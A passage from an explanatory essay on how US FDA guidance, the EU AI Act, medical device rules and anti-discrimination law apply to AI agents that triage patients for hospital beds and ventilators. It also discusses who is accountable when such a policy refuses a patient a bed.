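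A neural network that ranks patients for the last bed would have difficulty meeting the final criterion, because a doctor can't easily see why it ranked one patient first. *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), from the industry group Wireless Life Sciences, lists triage recommendations and patient prioritisation among the features that make software more likely to count as a device.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether software for time-critical decisions counts as a medical device. The FDA's 2022 guidance said that such software could not qualify for the exclusion from the device definition, and the new version dropped that line. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that more software can now escape regulation. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* objects that the guidance's own examples still treat time-critical uses as devices.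 A developer of a bed-allocation agent would be wise to assume that the agent is a device. Software that forecasts free beds probably is not, because the Cures Act separately excludes software for the administrative support of a hospital.

FDA authorisation would not show that the policy saves lives. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI devices the agency had authorised by December 2025.

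The European Union's AI Act classes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and registration. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives, as examples of high-risk software, systems that prioritise patients in an emergency department and systems that divide scarce hours of home care among eligible people. It places software that estimates recovery times for bed management outside the triage category. An agent that chose between our two patients would probably fall inside that category, at least when it ranks people arriving as emergencies.

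A triage tool that is also a medical device has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's device rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). Having a doctor review the output doesn't change the tool's classification. These readings come from non-binding draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026.

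Most of these duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including triage. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Osborne Clarke gives August 2028 as the date. A hospital could therefore introduce a triage agent in 2027 before the AI Act's main safeguards apply, although medical device rules might already cover it.

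Discrimination law applies whether or not software is a medical device. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act bars American hospitals that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, sex, age, disability or national origin through tools that support decisions about care. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule covers paper scores as well as software, so a hospital that replaced an agent with the SOFA score would still have to comply.

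This is a problem for the ventilator agent's fairness penalty, which counts patients of each race to make allocation more equal. A patient who lost a ventilator because of those counts might also call that discrimination. A hospital would need legal advice before using such a penalty. Even without the penalty, it would need data on race to check whether its policy treats groups unequally. In the EU, the July amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick.

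### Who answers for a refused bed?

If the woman recovering from surgery dies on the ward, her family may ask why she didn't get the bed. People chose the reward and the simulator's assumptions and decided to use the policy, so telling the family that the computer ranked her second would not answer their question.

Responsibility can easily get lost among the people and institutions involved. The developer can say that a doctor made the final decision, the doctor can say that the hospital told staff to follow the policy, and the hospital can say that a regulator authorised it. It is also unfair to hold a doctor wholly responsible for advice that arrived at three in the morning with two minutes to act and no usable explanation.

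A hospital can settle much of this before it uses the policy on patients. The developer should answer for software that doesn't work as described, and the hospital's leaders for the aims they chose, such as whether to save the most lives or treat the sickest first. On each shift, a named senior doctor should have the authority and the time to overrule the policy. The hospital should record the data the policy had, what it recommended and who made the decision, for patients who were refused as well as those who were admitted. The woman's family could then find out whether the data included her falling blood pressure when the policy ranked her, and whether anyone looked at her again after the bed was taken.
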